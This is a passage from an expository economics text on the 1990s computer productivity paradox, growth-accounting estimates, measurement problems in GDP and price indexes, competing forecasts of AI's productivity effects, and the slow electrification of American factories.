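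Research on individual firms supported the same conclusion. Since 1993, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had been presenting a paper, including at the Fed, which estimated that computers in several hundred large firms returned nearly 50% a year after depreciation. The transcripts contain very little discussion of it or similar academic work.

Most of Greenspan's colleagues were not persuaded. In 1992 David Stockton, a senior economist on the Fed's staff, put trend productivity growth at 1% and said he wouldn't bet on more. He pointed out that productivity usually jumps early in a recovery, and that after the recession of the early 1980s many people had mistaken such a jump for a new trend of 2% or more. In its February 1997 report to Congress, the Fed accepted that the statistics probably understated growth, but said it was less clear that the understatement had been getting worse. Blinder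 made the same objection. At that month's meeting Greenspan replied that the one thing the committee knew about the official productivity data was "that they are wrong".

He was right about 1996, which later revisions changed from a weak year to a strong one. But he had been making the case since 1992, and the staff were right about the earlier years. In the data available in 2004, productivity grew 0.5% in 1993, 1.3% in 1994 and 0.6% in 1995, so the 1992 jump was mostly a rebound. The Fed had also heard similar reports in 1983 and 1984, more than ten years before the boom, when committee members described businesses cutting overheads and expecting extraordinary gains from new electronics. A forecaster relying on executives' reports would have declared an acceleration in 1983, 1992 and 1996.

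In July 1997 Greenspan told Congress that nobody could yet tell a once-or-twice-a-century change from unusual variation within an ordinary business cycle. The Fed staff raised its estimate of the trend to 1.5% in May 1998, and its forecasts for 1997–2000 kept rising until the end of 1999.

### The high projections of 2001

CBO (2002) found that its five-year projections of output growth from 1992 to 1997 had been too pessimistic by more than a percentage point on average. By then, forecasters had already corrected for this by raising their estimates of productivity growth. Between January 1999 and January 2001, CBO's estimate rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, and the survey average rose from 1.7% to 2.5%.

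Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, made a careful case for higher projections. They found that labour productivity grew 2.4% a year in 1995–98, about one point faster than in 1990–95. Capital deepening accounted for 0.49 points of the acceleration and faster growth in total factor productivity for 0.63, while slower improvement in the skills of the workforce subtracted 0.12. Both gains depended heavily on computer prices, which fell 28% a year in 1995–98, compared with 15% a year before. Cheaper computers led firms to buy more of them, and the progress that made them cheaper counted as total factor productivity growth in the industries that produced them. Industries that mainly used computers, such as finance, still showed weak productivity growth.

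Jorgenson and Stiroh warned that nothing guaranteed prices would keep falling as fast as they had. A forecaster who put 2.7% into a ten-year projection was therefore assuming that chip prices would keep falling at that pace, even if the projection never mentioned chips.

Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had been one of the leading sceptics. In 1999 he argued that productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90% of the economy. He raised his estimate of the trend in 2000, partly because the national accounts had changed. That year he told a Senate Budget Committee briefing, in *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?* (2000), that output had been growing faster than anyone had thought feasible in 1997. He raised his estimate again in 2003.

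The productivity data from the early 2000s were persuasive. Recessions normally hurt productivity, but it grew 2.2% in 2001, 4.8% in 2002 and 4.2% in 2003. Between the first quarters of 2003 and 2004 it rose 5.4%, the largest increase since 1965. The boom ended soon afterward, and growth slowed to 1.3% a year from mid-2004 to mid-2007.

Some economists noticed part of the problem. Relative to prices in general, chip prices fell about 38% in 2004, compared with an average of 65% a year in 1998–2000. Anderson and Kliesen concluded in 2005 that the most optimistic projections were no longer credible and that trend productivity growth would probably be between 1.33% and 2.45%. The ten projections Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had collected in 2002 were all between 2% and 3%. Even in 2008, after three weak years, some economists thought a return to slow growth was unlikely.

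Output per hour grew 1.5% a year in 2007–19 in current data, near the bottom of Anderson and Kliesen's range and below all ten of the earlier projections. Growth of 2.7% a year would have left output per hour about 15% higher by 2019. The recession of 2007–09 explains some of the shortfall, but Gordon and Sayed estimate that growth in the 2010s would have been 1.9% a year without its effects, which is still well below 2.7%.

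CBO's ten-year projection from 2001 looks better if judged only by its average, because the surge of 2001–03 offset some of the later weakness. But it was wrong about the direction of growth, which matters more to anyone using it to look further ahead. CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023) shows a similar reversal in its two-year forecasts of output. Both CBO and the Federal Reserve tended to predict too little growth in the 1980s and 1990s and have tended to predict too much since 2000.

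## Why a small input could not move the national total

Some forecasters in the mid-1990s reasonably left computers out of their projections, because computers earned so little of the national income that even a very fast increase in their number could add only a fraction of a percentage point to growth. This reasoning was accurate for the years up to 1995 but inaccurate for the years that followed. Economists now use almost the same reasoning to forecast the effects of AI.

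### Shares and growth rates

Growth accounting rests on one equation:

output growth = (computers' share × growth of computers) + (other capital's share × its growth) + (labour's share × its growth) + TFP growth

An input's share is the portion of total income it earns. Economists weight inputs by these shares because they assume that firms buy each kind of equipment until the last dollar spent on it earns the same net return as a dollar spent on anything else. On that assumption, 1% more of an input that earns 1% of income raises output by about 0.01%.

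Suppose an economy produces $1,000 a year and $10 of that is income from computers, a share of 1%. If the stock of computers grows 20%, that income rises by $2 and output grows 0.2%. At that share, the stock would have to double every year to add a percentage point to growth.

Most firms own their computers, so economists have to estimate what the machines earn. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, explain the method with personal computers in 1997. A computer had to earn about 4% after costs to match other investments, plus enough to cover depreciation of about 30% and a 34% fall in computer prices. A computer worth $1,000 therefore had to bring in about $680 that year. Computers' share of income is this rate multiplied by the value of all computers and divided by total income.

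### The estimates up to the early 1990s

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, both at the Federal Reserve, had first done this calculation in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh published a similar one in 1995. Triplett put the two sets of results side by side, using updated figures from Jorgenson and Stiroh.

| Estimate | Period | Output growth (% a year) | Computers' contribution (points) |
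|---|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | 1970–79 | 3.42 | 0.09 |
| Oliner and Sichel | 1980–92 | 2.27 | 0.21 |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1979–85 | 2.35 | 0.15 |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1985–90 | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1990–96 | 2.36 | 0.12 |

In 1993 computers made up 2% of the capital stock on Oliner and Sichel's measure and earned 0.9% of income. Jorgenson and Stiroh put them at 0.5% of the stock, partly because they also counted land and household durables as capital.

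Oliner and Sichel tested several assumptions that would raise their estimate. Counting all information equipment, including telephones and copiers, raised the contribution to 0.35 points. Counting computers, software and the staff who worked with them gave 0.40 points for 1987–93. Some studies of individual firms had found that computers earned much higher returns than other equipment, and assuming those higher returns gave 0.3 to 0.4 points. According to the statistics of the time, labour productivity growth had fallen by 1.8 points after 1973, so even the highest estimate would have offset less than a quarter of the drop. In their 2000 paper, they wrote that there had been no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations".

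The method can't show that computers are unusually productive, because it assumes they earn an ordinary return. Any output beyond that return would have appeared in the TFP remainder. But measured TFP was barely growing, so any hidden gain was probably small unless something else was lowering TFP or the output figures were wrong.

### What changed after 1995

When Oliner and Sichel repeated the exercise in 2000, they got a very different answer. In the first half of the 1990s, the stock of computer hardware grew about 17% a year and earned 1.4% of income, so it contributed about a quarter of a point. In 1996–98, its share of income was 1.65% and its contribution was about 0.6 points, which implies that the stock grew roughly 36% a year.

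Most of that change came from the growth rate. The rise in share alone would have brought the contribution to 0.28 points, while the faster growth alone would have brought it to about 0.50. Computers were still a small input in 1998, but firms were adding them twice as fast because computer prices were falling almost twice as fast as before. Real business investment in computers more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1999. Someone who had learned in 1994 that computers were too small to matter would have been watching their share instead of their growth rate.

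Output per hour grew about 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s and nearly 2.7% in the second. Oliner and Sichel attributed almost half a percentage point of the increase to firms using more computers, software and communication equipment per hour worked, and another quarter of a point to the computer industry becoming much better at making computers and chips. Together these explained about two-thirds of the acceleration.

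The second effect shows that an industry with a small share of sales can still contribute a lot to productivity growth. Computer makers and their chip suppliers made up a tiny part of total sales in the late 1990s, but they accounted for nearly two-fifths of TFP growth in nonfarm business because their productivity was growing so fast.

Oliner and Sichel inferred that speed from prices. If chip prices fall steeply while the cost of inputs stays about the same, manufacturers must be getting more chips from the same inputs, unless they are accepting less profit. Oliner and Sichel checked Intel, whose profit margin had risen from 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, and concluded that the gains were real. But later work estimated that margins across the chip industry had narrowed between 1995 and 2001. In *Explaining a Productive Decade* (2007), Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh therefore advised some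 caution about treating price falls as a measure of technical progress.

### How far the estimates spread

Other economists used the same official data and estimated computer hardware's contribution in the late 1990s at anywhere from less than zero to more than 0.8 points.

The highest estimate came from Karl Whelan, then at the Federal Reserve. *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* compares a computer to a lightbulb that burns at full power for exactly ten years. The bulb loses about a tenth of its resale value each year, but it gives as much light in year nine as in year one. The official measure of the computer stock marked machines down as they lost value, so Whelan thought it understated how much computing firms had available. Whelan's stock was about a third larger, which made the estimated contribution of computer use about a third larger too. By this estimate, making and using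 computers accounted for all of the improvement in productivity growth in 1996–98 over the previous twenty years.

The version of Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimate that Oliner and Sichel compared with their own was 0.36 points. Jorgenson and Stiroh measured a broader economy, which included the services people get from their own homes, and assumed that new equipment takes a year to become useful. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, estimated that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s because installing them disrupted firms' normal work. Oliner and Sichel found this hard to accept, because Kiley's model implied that training and support costs would fall sharply once the investment boom ended, whereas even old computer systems need a lot of support.

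The late-1990s estimates depended heavily on assumptions about how machines age and how much trouble they cause. The early-1990s conclusion was more robust because the contribution stayed small under all the usual variations.

By 2007 Oliner and colleagues had several more years of data and a method that adjusted for installation costs and for how intensively firms used their equipment. They found that information technology more than accounted for the speed-up in labour productivity growth in 1995–2000. After 2000 its contribution dropped, yet labour productivity grew even faster, at over 2.8% a year. TFP growth outside the technology industries had risen by about three-quarters of a percentage point. The industries with the largest gains in the early 2000s tended to be those whose profits had fallen most, which suggests the gains came from cost-cutting that firms could do only once.

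They projected labour productivity growth of about 2.25% a year, with a range of 1.25% to 3.25%. Actual growth over 2005–18 was 1.4% a year, near the bottom of that range. Growth accounting had explained the boom well in hindsight, but to forecast with it they still had to guess how fast chips and TFP in the rest of the economy would improve.

### Economists who doubted the computer story

Robert Gordon agreed with Oliner and Sichel about the computer industry but not about the rest of the economy. He used the same share arithmetic. Output per hour at computer manufacturers grew 25.1% a year before 1995 and 35.1% after, while computers rose from 0.9% to 1.5% of business output. Multiplying each period's growth rate by its share and subtracting gives an extra 0.3 points of productivity growth for the whole economy. After adjusting for the business cycle and changes in price measurement, Gordon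 estimated that trend productivity growth had risen by only 0.3 points, so his figures leave no increase from the firms that used computers.

The 1999 revision of the national accounts then raised Gordon's estimate of the acceleration to about 0.5 points, while the computer industry's contribution hardly changed. That left about 0.2 points that the computer industry did not explain, so the strongest version of the claim no longer held.

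Studies of particular industries gave Gordon some support. Jorgenson and Stiroh found weak productivity growth in industries that mainly used computers, and saw little sign that gains spread from the makers of technology to its users. In *Return of the Solow Paradox* (2014), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues found little evidence that, outside the computer industry itself, manufacturers that used computers heavily had improved faster than others since the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, it was because employment fell faster than output.

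The estimates also fit Griliches's view that the slowdown was not a computer problem, since an input that adds 0.2 points is too small to cause or offset a drop of 1.8 points.

Triplett used simple arithmetic to show why a growing number of new products each year need not speed up growth. Suppose an economy has 100 products and ten of them are new this year. To keep the same rate of improvement, it needs 11 new products next year and 26 ten years from now.

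Triplett used the grocery store as an example. The average American store carried about 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994, so growth slowed from about 6% a year in the first period to 3.5% in the second. Counting products is a crude measure, as Triplett admitted, and it doesn't show how much any of them matter. But comparing growth rates in this way is a useful check on any list of impressive new AI products.

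### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applies the share argument to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), using Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a cost saving affects only some activities, the gain to the whole economy is roughly those activities' share of GDP times the saving.

Acemoglu's estimate has four inputs:

- AI could do most of the work in tasks that make up about 20% of the economy.
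- Automating them would pay within ten years in about 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
- Where firms did use AI, it would save about 27% of labour costs.
- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of those tasks, so the total saving would be about 14%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a rise in TFP of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn.

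The estimate uses 2023 ratings of which tasks AI could do, and cost savings from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. It is a forecast about similar tools spreading at a moderate speed.

Acemoglu's figure also covers only TFP. Data centres and chips count as capital, and they add to growth as computers did in the 1990s. If AI equipment earned 0.5% of national income and its stock grew 60% a year, it would add 0.3 percentage points to annual output growth. That is several times his figure, even with no rise in TFP.

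### Checking the inputs

Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model reworked the calculation a year later in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). Using the same ratings, Arnon put the exposed part of the economy at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure. The original raters had given a score of 0.5 to tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half the work, and left those tasks out because he counted only tasks above one half. Arnon followed the raters' definitions and counted them at 70%. This seems the better reading, so the first input is probably about double what Acemoglu assumed, even for the AI of 2023.

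Arnon kept the 23%, which is the weakest of the inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision (systems that inspect images) that examined where a purpose-built system would cost less than the workers it replaced. A firm that wants to check photographs of machine parts has to pay for a system that does only that. A general chatbot can serve many tasks for one subscription, so the share of tasks worth automating could be a good deal higher. Actual use is still limited, though. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found adoption "widespread but shallow" at most firms, mainly in the form of subscriptions. That finding describes current use and is little guide to how far profitable use will eventually spread.

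The saving per task has held up better. Arnon lists seven studies of tools such as chatbots for customer service staff and coding assistants, with gains from around 10% to 55% and an average of about 25%. But a person still did the job in nearly all of them. If AI does the whole task, the saving could be far larger, and the overall gain would then depend on how many tasks that applies to. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from the AI company Anthropic that uses the same formula, and the gap between them comes from the gain per task.

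With these inputs, and with savings that rise slowly to 40%, Arnon projects that AI will raise TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost peaks at about 0.2 points a year in the early 2030s and then fades, because a firm can automate a task only once.

Arnon's path also gives AI a contribution of only 0.01 points in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027. The first three months of revisions alone routinely move a year's productivity growth by several times that much. Arnon's model therefore predicts no visible AI effect in the national total, which is what a St. Louis Fed study had found by July 2026 (described in Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*). A forecaster who expected large but late gains would have predicted the same result.

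### Which assumption would have to fail

The table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time and then together. The higher values are illustrative, except the 40% for exposure, which is Arnon's.

| Change to the inputs | TFP gain over ten years (%) | Added growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 40% of the economy exposed, not 20% | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 80% of labour costs saved per task, not 27% | 2.0 | 0.19 |
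| All exposed tasks worth automating, not 23% | 2.9 | 0.28 |
| 40% exposed and all worth automating | 5.7 | 0.56 |
| All three changes | 17 | 1.6 |

Annual TFP growth rose by about one percentage point during the computer boom of 1997–2005. No single input change would bring AI's contribution to a third of that. All three changes together would exceed it, though the formula is an approximation for small changes and becomes less accurate at that size. The share of exposed tasks worth automating has the largest single effect and the least evidence behind it.

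*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 US industries that together yield up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year over the next decade. That is about 9% in total, or 14 times Acemoglu's figure, and would nearly match the boom. The paper also considers the Baumol effect, which could reduce the total gain. When some industries become much more productive, their prices fall and they can shrink as a share of spending, so industries with slow productivity growth, such as care work, count for more in the total. In the paper's model, the effect stays small if customers readily switch to what has become cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

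All these estimates mainly count savings on work that people already do. The executives in the Baslandze survey reported that their gains came mostly from innovation and higher demand, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out. Some of those gains may be sales taken from competitors. Triplett made the same point about computers, which could help one firm at another's expense and add nothing to the national total.

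The largest omission is research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu leaves out the channels that matter most, and that heavier use of computing in research could by itself double productivity growth. Suppose researchers' pay is 2% of GDP and AI lets each of them do twice as much. The share formula treats this as a 50% saving on 2% of the economy, a one-time gain of 1%. But if research produces one percentage point of TFP growth a year, and doubling research doubles that growth, the gain is an extra point every year.

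That second step may well fail. Twice as much analysis won't yield twice as many discoveries if laboratories, clinical trials or factories are the bottleneck, or if new ideas keep getting harder to find. Arnon leaves the effect on innovation out of the model and allows that it could be positive or negative. A forecast of transformative AI depends far more on that effect, which can't be estimated from a wage share, than on whether 20% or 40% of tasks are exposed.

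## Output that the statistics did not count

The share method assumes that computers earned only an ordinary return. They might have earned more without anyone noticing, because even after the 1999 revision, statisticians had no good measure of output in much of the service sector, where most of the computers were.

### Industries without a natural unit of output

*Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (Griliches 1998, reprinting a January 1994 address) divided American industries by how measurable their output was. The "measurable" group included farming, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities, while construction, trade, finance, other services and government fell outside it. The measurable group shrank from 48.7% of output in 1947 to 30.9% in 1990, and more than three-quarters of computer investment went to the other industries. Griliches thought the gains there were probably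 real but "largely invisible in the data".

Bank output is hard to measure, even by counting transactions, because it has no unit like the tonne for wheat. According to studies that Triplett reviewed, a cash machine transaction cost about half as much as one with a human teller, but customers then made about twice as many transactions for the same volume of business, so the banks saved little. Whether output doubled depends on whether two small withdrawals are worth more than one large one. Health care has a similar problem, since a price index based on the cost of a day in hospital leaves out the benefit to a patient who recovers in three days instead of six.

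Bad measurement does not always hide growth. Triplett preferred researchers' alternative measures of bank output, but those measures did not seem to show faster growth. One study found that total factor productivity in banking fell while the official labour productivity series rose sharply.

### How an overstated price index hides growth

Griliches found a clear case of price-index error in generic drugs. Suppose a company sells 100 packs of a medicine at $10 each, for $1,000. The patent expires, and the next year patients buy 50 packs of the brand at $10 and 50 packs of an identical generic at $5, for $750. Official statistics at the time treated the generic as a separate product. Neither product's price had changed, so the index showed no inflation and real output appeared to fall 25%. Treating the two as one medicine would have shown that the average price fell 25% and output stayed at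 100 packs. If the industry's hours had not changed, measured labour productivity would have fallen 25% even though output per hour was the same. Griliches thought this might explain why the drug industry, one of the heaviest spenders on research, had dismal productivity growth in the 1980s.

Errors of this kind also affected the Consumer Price Index (CPI). The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), written for the Senate Finance Committee, estimated that the CPI would overstate rises in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. The index followed a fixed basket of goods while shoppers switched to cheaper ones, and it missed savings from switching to discount stores. It also understated improvements in quality and added new products late. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the CPI about a decade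 after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by about 80%.

BEA uses components of the CPI to deflate about 57% of business output, as Anderson and Kliesen note, so bias in the CPI affects measured productivity. If those components had the full 1.1 points of bias, measured output growth was about 0.6 points a year too low. The true effect was probably smaller, since part of the bias came from the fixed basket, which BEA had dropped from the national accounts in 1996. Even an error of 0.4 points would have been large compared with the 1.5% growth of the early 1990s.

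### Hedonic price indexes and the dispute over them

Until 1986 the national accounts assumed that computer prices never changed. BEA then introduced a hedonic index, which adjusts prices for quality. Statisticians collect the prices and specifications of many models and use a regression to estimate how much more buyers pay for each increase in speed or memory.

Suppose last year's computer cost $2,000, and this year's costs the same but is faster. The regression shows that buyers pay $300 more for the extra speed. A machine this fast would therefore have cost $2,300 last year, so the price of a given amount of computing has fallen from $2,300 to $2,000, or 13%. A maker that sells 1,000 machines in both years takes in $2 million each year, but its real output has grown 15%.

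BEA's new index fell about 15% a year. By one estimate that Griliches cites, the index alone accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s. Critics thought the index fell too fast, which would have exaggerated the computer puzzle.

The economist Edward Denison called price falls on this scale unprecedented. Triplett answered that they only looked unprecedented because nobody had published similar indexes for other products. Researchers later found comparable declines for medical scanners, for semiconductors and for cars in the early twentieth century. Denison also objected that a hedonic index measures what buyers will pay for quality, not what quality costs to produce. Triplett replied that the estimates can be interpreted either way, and that nobody had shown that the two differed for computers.

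Other critics pointed out that people typed letters no faster on their powerful new computers than before. This is a fair complaint about computers, but it doesn't show an error in the price index, because the buyer paid for the capacity even though the typist was the bottleneck. If the capacity sat idle, the accounts would correctly show more capital and no more output, and therefore lower total factor productivity.

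Triplett showed that the computer price index fell too slowly because it adjusted for better hardware but not for more or better software. Paul McCarthy had argued in 1997 that the index must fall too fast because it ignored the software sold with each machine, whose price was falling more slowly than the hardware's.

Triplett and Griliches agreed that the index was sound, but BEA had not treated other products the same way. The accounts recorded steeply falling prices for computers but not for the chips that computer makers bought, so they overstated computer makers' productivity and, by the same reasoning, understated chip makers' progress.

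### Benefits without a price

A cash machine open at midnight saves customers time, but banks typically didn't charge for the service, so the benefit had no price and never entered GDP. Software with icons and menus raises labour productivity if it helps an office worker finish sooner, but if it only makes the day more pleasant, the benefit is what Triplett calls consumption on the job, which does not appear in any statistic.

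The value of such conveniences is hard to estimate. One large bank quickly lost many customers when it pushed them towards machines, because people wanted human tellers as well. Triplett guessed that poor measurement of services made productivity look lower than it was, but not by enough to explain Solow's remark.

### Did the uncounted part grow?

Blinder's objection about the 1990s also applies to a slowdown. Uncounted output can explain a slowdown only if more output goes uncounted afterwards than before. For published growth to fall from 3% to 1% a year while true growth stayed at 3%, statisticians would have to start missing two percentage points of growth every year.

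The uncounted part of output could have grown after 1973 because services were expanding. The industries Griliches classed as hard to measure grew from 59.7% of output in 1969 to 69.1% in 1990. Even if statisticians missed two points of growth a year in all of those industries, that shift would have hidden only about 0.2 points more than before, and the figures of the time showed a slowdown of 1.8 points. Triplett added that this kind of error would have built up gradually, whereas the slowdown was abrupt.

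The argument returned when productivity growth fell again after 2004, while smartphones and social media were spreading. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) recalculated growth with better prices for computers, communications equipment and software, and with a wider definition of investment. Their corrections raised growth both before and after 2004, but by more in 1995–2004, when the United States still made much more of its own computer equipment. The corrected slowdown in labour productivity was therefore slightly larger than the official one. Growth also slowed in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, such as manufacturing, utilities and retail trade.

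Byrne and colleagues did not deny that free online services are valuable. They compared using these services to watching television or playing football with one's children, where people use their own time to produce something for themselves. Such activities make people better off without making businesses more productive, so it is correct to leave them out of business productivity.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, estimated that the statistics would have to have missed about $2.7 trillion of American output in 2015, or $8,400 per person, for mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown. The largest published estimate of what people gain from the internet is about a third of that, even though it puts a generous value on the time they spend online. Productivity growth slowed in other advanced economies too, and it did not slow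 more in those that used or produced more information technology. If all the missing output had come from the industries that make and service digital technology, their true labour productivity would have risen 363% in 11 years.

Syverson also compared total income with total output, which should be equal. If firms were paying staff to make things they then gave away, recorded income would exceed recorded output. Income did exceed output by about 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004, but the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and the extra income was profit rather than pay. None of these tests is decisive alone, as Syverson says, but together they make it unlikely that growth never slowed.

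### AI in the national accounts

The US national accounts have no separate category for AI. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Economy* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a BEA working paper, explains where AI spending is recorded instead. The table applies that treatment and the standard GDP rules to typical cases.

| Spending or use | Treatment | Effect on GDP |
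|---|---|---|
| A company develops its own model | Investment in research and development | Rises |
| A company buys custom software with AI in it | Investment in software | Rises |
| A software firm licenses an AI coding tool for three months | Input used up in production | Rises only if the firm's own output rises |
| A cloud company installs imported chips | Investment, with imports subtracted | Little change at first |
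| Someone pays for a chatbot at home | Consumption | Rises |
| Someone uses a free chatbot at home | None | None |

In one example, a firm pays $25 for an AI coding tool and uses it to write software that it sells for $100. GDP includes the $100 once, with $25 credited to the AI company and $75 to the software firm. Adding the tool's $25 to the $100 would count it twice. If the tool lets the firm finish in fewer hours, labour productivity rises, although the statistics do not show that AI was the reason.

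AI work inside firms enters GDP through what those firms sell, so statisticians miss it when they measure those products badly. Software that firms write for themselves is a likely case. The 1999 revision values this software at its production cost, so if AI halved the cost of writing a program, recorded investment would also halve, even though the firm had the same program.

Imported equipment causes a different problem. If an American company spends $100 on servers and $80 of that pays for imports, investment rises $100, imports rise $80 and GDP rises only $20. Harici's *AI boom creates analytical challenge for central banks*, a 2026 news report, quotes Federal Reserve economists on how GDP is harder to interpret because much AI equipment is imported and there is no AI category. GDP correctly excludes the imported servers because other countries made them, but they still add to American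 capital and can raise output per hour later.

Errors in chip prices also mostly cancel out in GDP, since they affect investment and imports alike, but they still distort the capital stock. If chips improve faster than the price indexes show, firms have more computing power than the accounts record, and growth that came from capital deepening is counted as total factor productivity. A rise in total factor productivity could then look like a broad gain from using AI when it came from buying more chips.

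Statisticians are working on some of these gaps. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper, estimates AI investment in Europe by applying ratios from patents, university courses and workforce data to the existing accounts. The 2025 international accounting standard counts data that firms collect for their own use as investment. BEA's *Toward Economics Statistics On* gives an experimental estimate that this adds only 0.07 percentage points to average annual growth for 2002–24, too little to change the overall picture of growth in those years.

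### Pricing a service that improves every month

No official price index for AI exists. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) say in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* that statisticians would probably need private data to build one, and that new government surveys would take many years. They expect the choice of prices to matter most for chips and servers.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) builds an index from the prices on an online marketplace for AI models. It sorts models into tiers by benchmark score and follows the cheapest model in each tier. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and the price per token fell about 97% a year. But answers to benchmark questions got about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a given amount of AI work fell about 94% a year. On that basis, the AI economy was worth about $250 billion in 2025, up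 145% in dollars and about 2,600% in real terms.

When a price falls this fast, measured growth depends on the index formula. Suppose an economy spends $4 of its $1,000 on AI. The next year it spends $9 on 27 times as much AI, while the other $996 of output doesn't change. At the first year's prices, the new AI output is worth $108 and the economy grew 10.4%. At the second year's prices, the old AI output was worth only 33 cents and the economy grew 0.9%. The formula for US real GDP takes a geometric average of the two, which gives 5.5%. Almost all of that growth comes from valuing the second year's AI output at the first year's prices.

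Korinek and McKelvey calculate that their price index could add at most two percentage points to real US GDP growth in 2024 and four in 2025. These upper bounds assume that every improvement in AI passes straight into final goods and services. They reasonably reject that assumption, because benchmark scores may be a poor guide to economic value and people often use powerful models for simple tasks. They accept the findings of Byrne and colleagues and of Syverson, and they do not claim that errors in measuring AI currently change the headline figures much. Forecasters should not add those two or four points to the official growth rate.

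Free chatbots do not justify a large correction either. The $250 billion estimate starts from the computing power AI companies use, so it already includes free use, and it is less than 1% of GDP. Free use at home is the kind of benefit that Byrne and colleagues exclude from business productivity. When someone uses a free chatbot at work, any extra output appears in the employer's sales.

Korinek and McKelvey expect the measurement problem to grow. Computers and the internet needed people to use them, which limited both the gains and the errors in measuring them. AI might replace those people. If it does, they think AI prices would stop falling so fast, because AI would be competing with human wages rather than with older models, and growth might suddenly appear in the official figures.

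When AI replaces a professional service, measured productivity depends on whether statisticians treat the AI version as the same product. Suppose lawyers draft 100 contracts a year at $1,000 each, and the next year clients have 50 of them drafted by an AI service at $100 each. If the AI contracts are just as good, lawyers and the AI service together still produce 100 contracts with half the lawyers' hours, so output per hour has doubled. But if statisticians treat the AI contract as a separate product, as they once treated generic drugs, they will see spending fall from $100,000 to $55,000 with no change in prices, and record a 45% fall in output and a 10% rise in productivity.

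## How technologies spread and what AI adoption figures count

Triplett also listed delay among the explanations for the missing computer gains. Paul David, the Stanford historian whose work Greenspan drew on, had made that case in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. American factories used electric motors for nearly forty years before the factories' productivity surged. If David was right, weak productivity figures in a technology's early decades are poor evidence about its eventual effect. Commentators now apply the same argument to AI, and they judge how far along AI is by the share of people and firms that use it. In 2026, estimates of that share range from about 25% to nearly 90%.

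### Electric motors in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and manufacturers probably used their first electric motors in 1883. The table shows how much of the power capacity driving factory machinery was electric at the end of each decade, alongside manufacturing output per hour. Both come from data in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982).

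| Year | Electric share of factory power (%) | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Growth over the previous ten years (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3 | 127 | 2.4 |
| 1899 | 5 | 146 | 1.4 |
| 1909 | 25 | 167 | 1.3 |
| 1919 | 53 | 187 | 1.1 |
| 1929 | 78 | 322 | 5.6 |

Productivity growth drifted down for thirty years while motors took over more than half of factory power. Then it rose fivefold in the 1920s.

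The delay came from how factories worked. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and an engine breakdown stopped the whole building.

The first manufacturers to buy large motors kept this arrangement, replacing the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Motors were cleaner and easier to control than steam engines, and sometimes cheaper to run, but work on the factory floor stayed the same. During the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. In the last stage, which engineers called unit drive,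 every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain why unit drive mattered much more than the earlier stages. Once wires carried power to each machine, managers could arrange machines in the order the work needed them, so materials moved through the plant faster and without doubling back. Factories could occupy a single storey, with lighter walls that no longer had to support heavy shafts. Managers could also rearrange one department without stopping the others.

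A firm needed a new building to get most of these gains. The old ones still worked, so replacing them early did not pay, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional utilities took over from generators inside individual plants. Strong investment in the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build from scratch. Devine's capital figures fit this account. Manufacturers' output per unit of capital fell 30% between 1899 and 1919, while many of them were adding motors to plants designed for steam, and then rose 52% over the next ten years. Some older plants were still turning line shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

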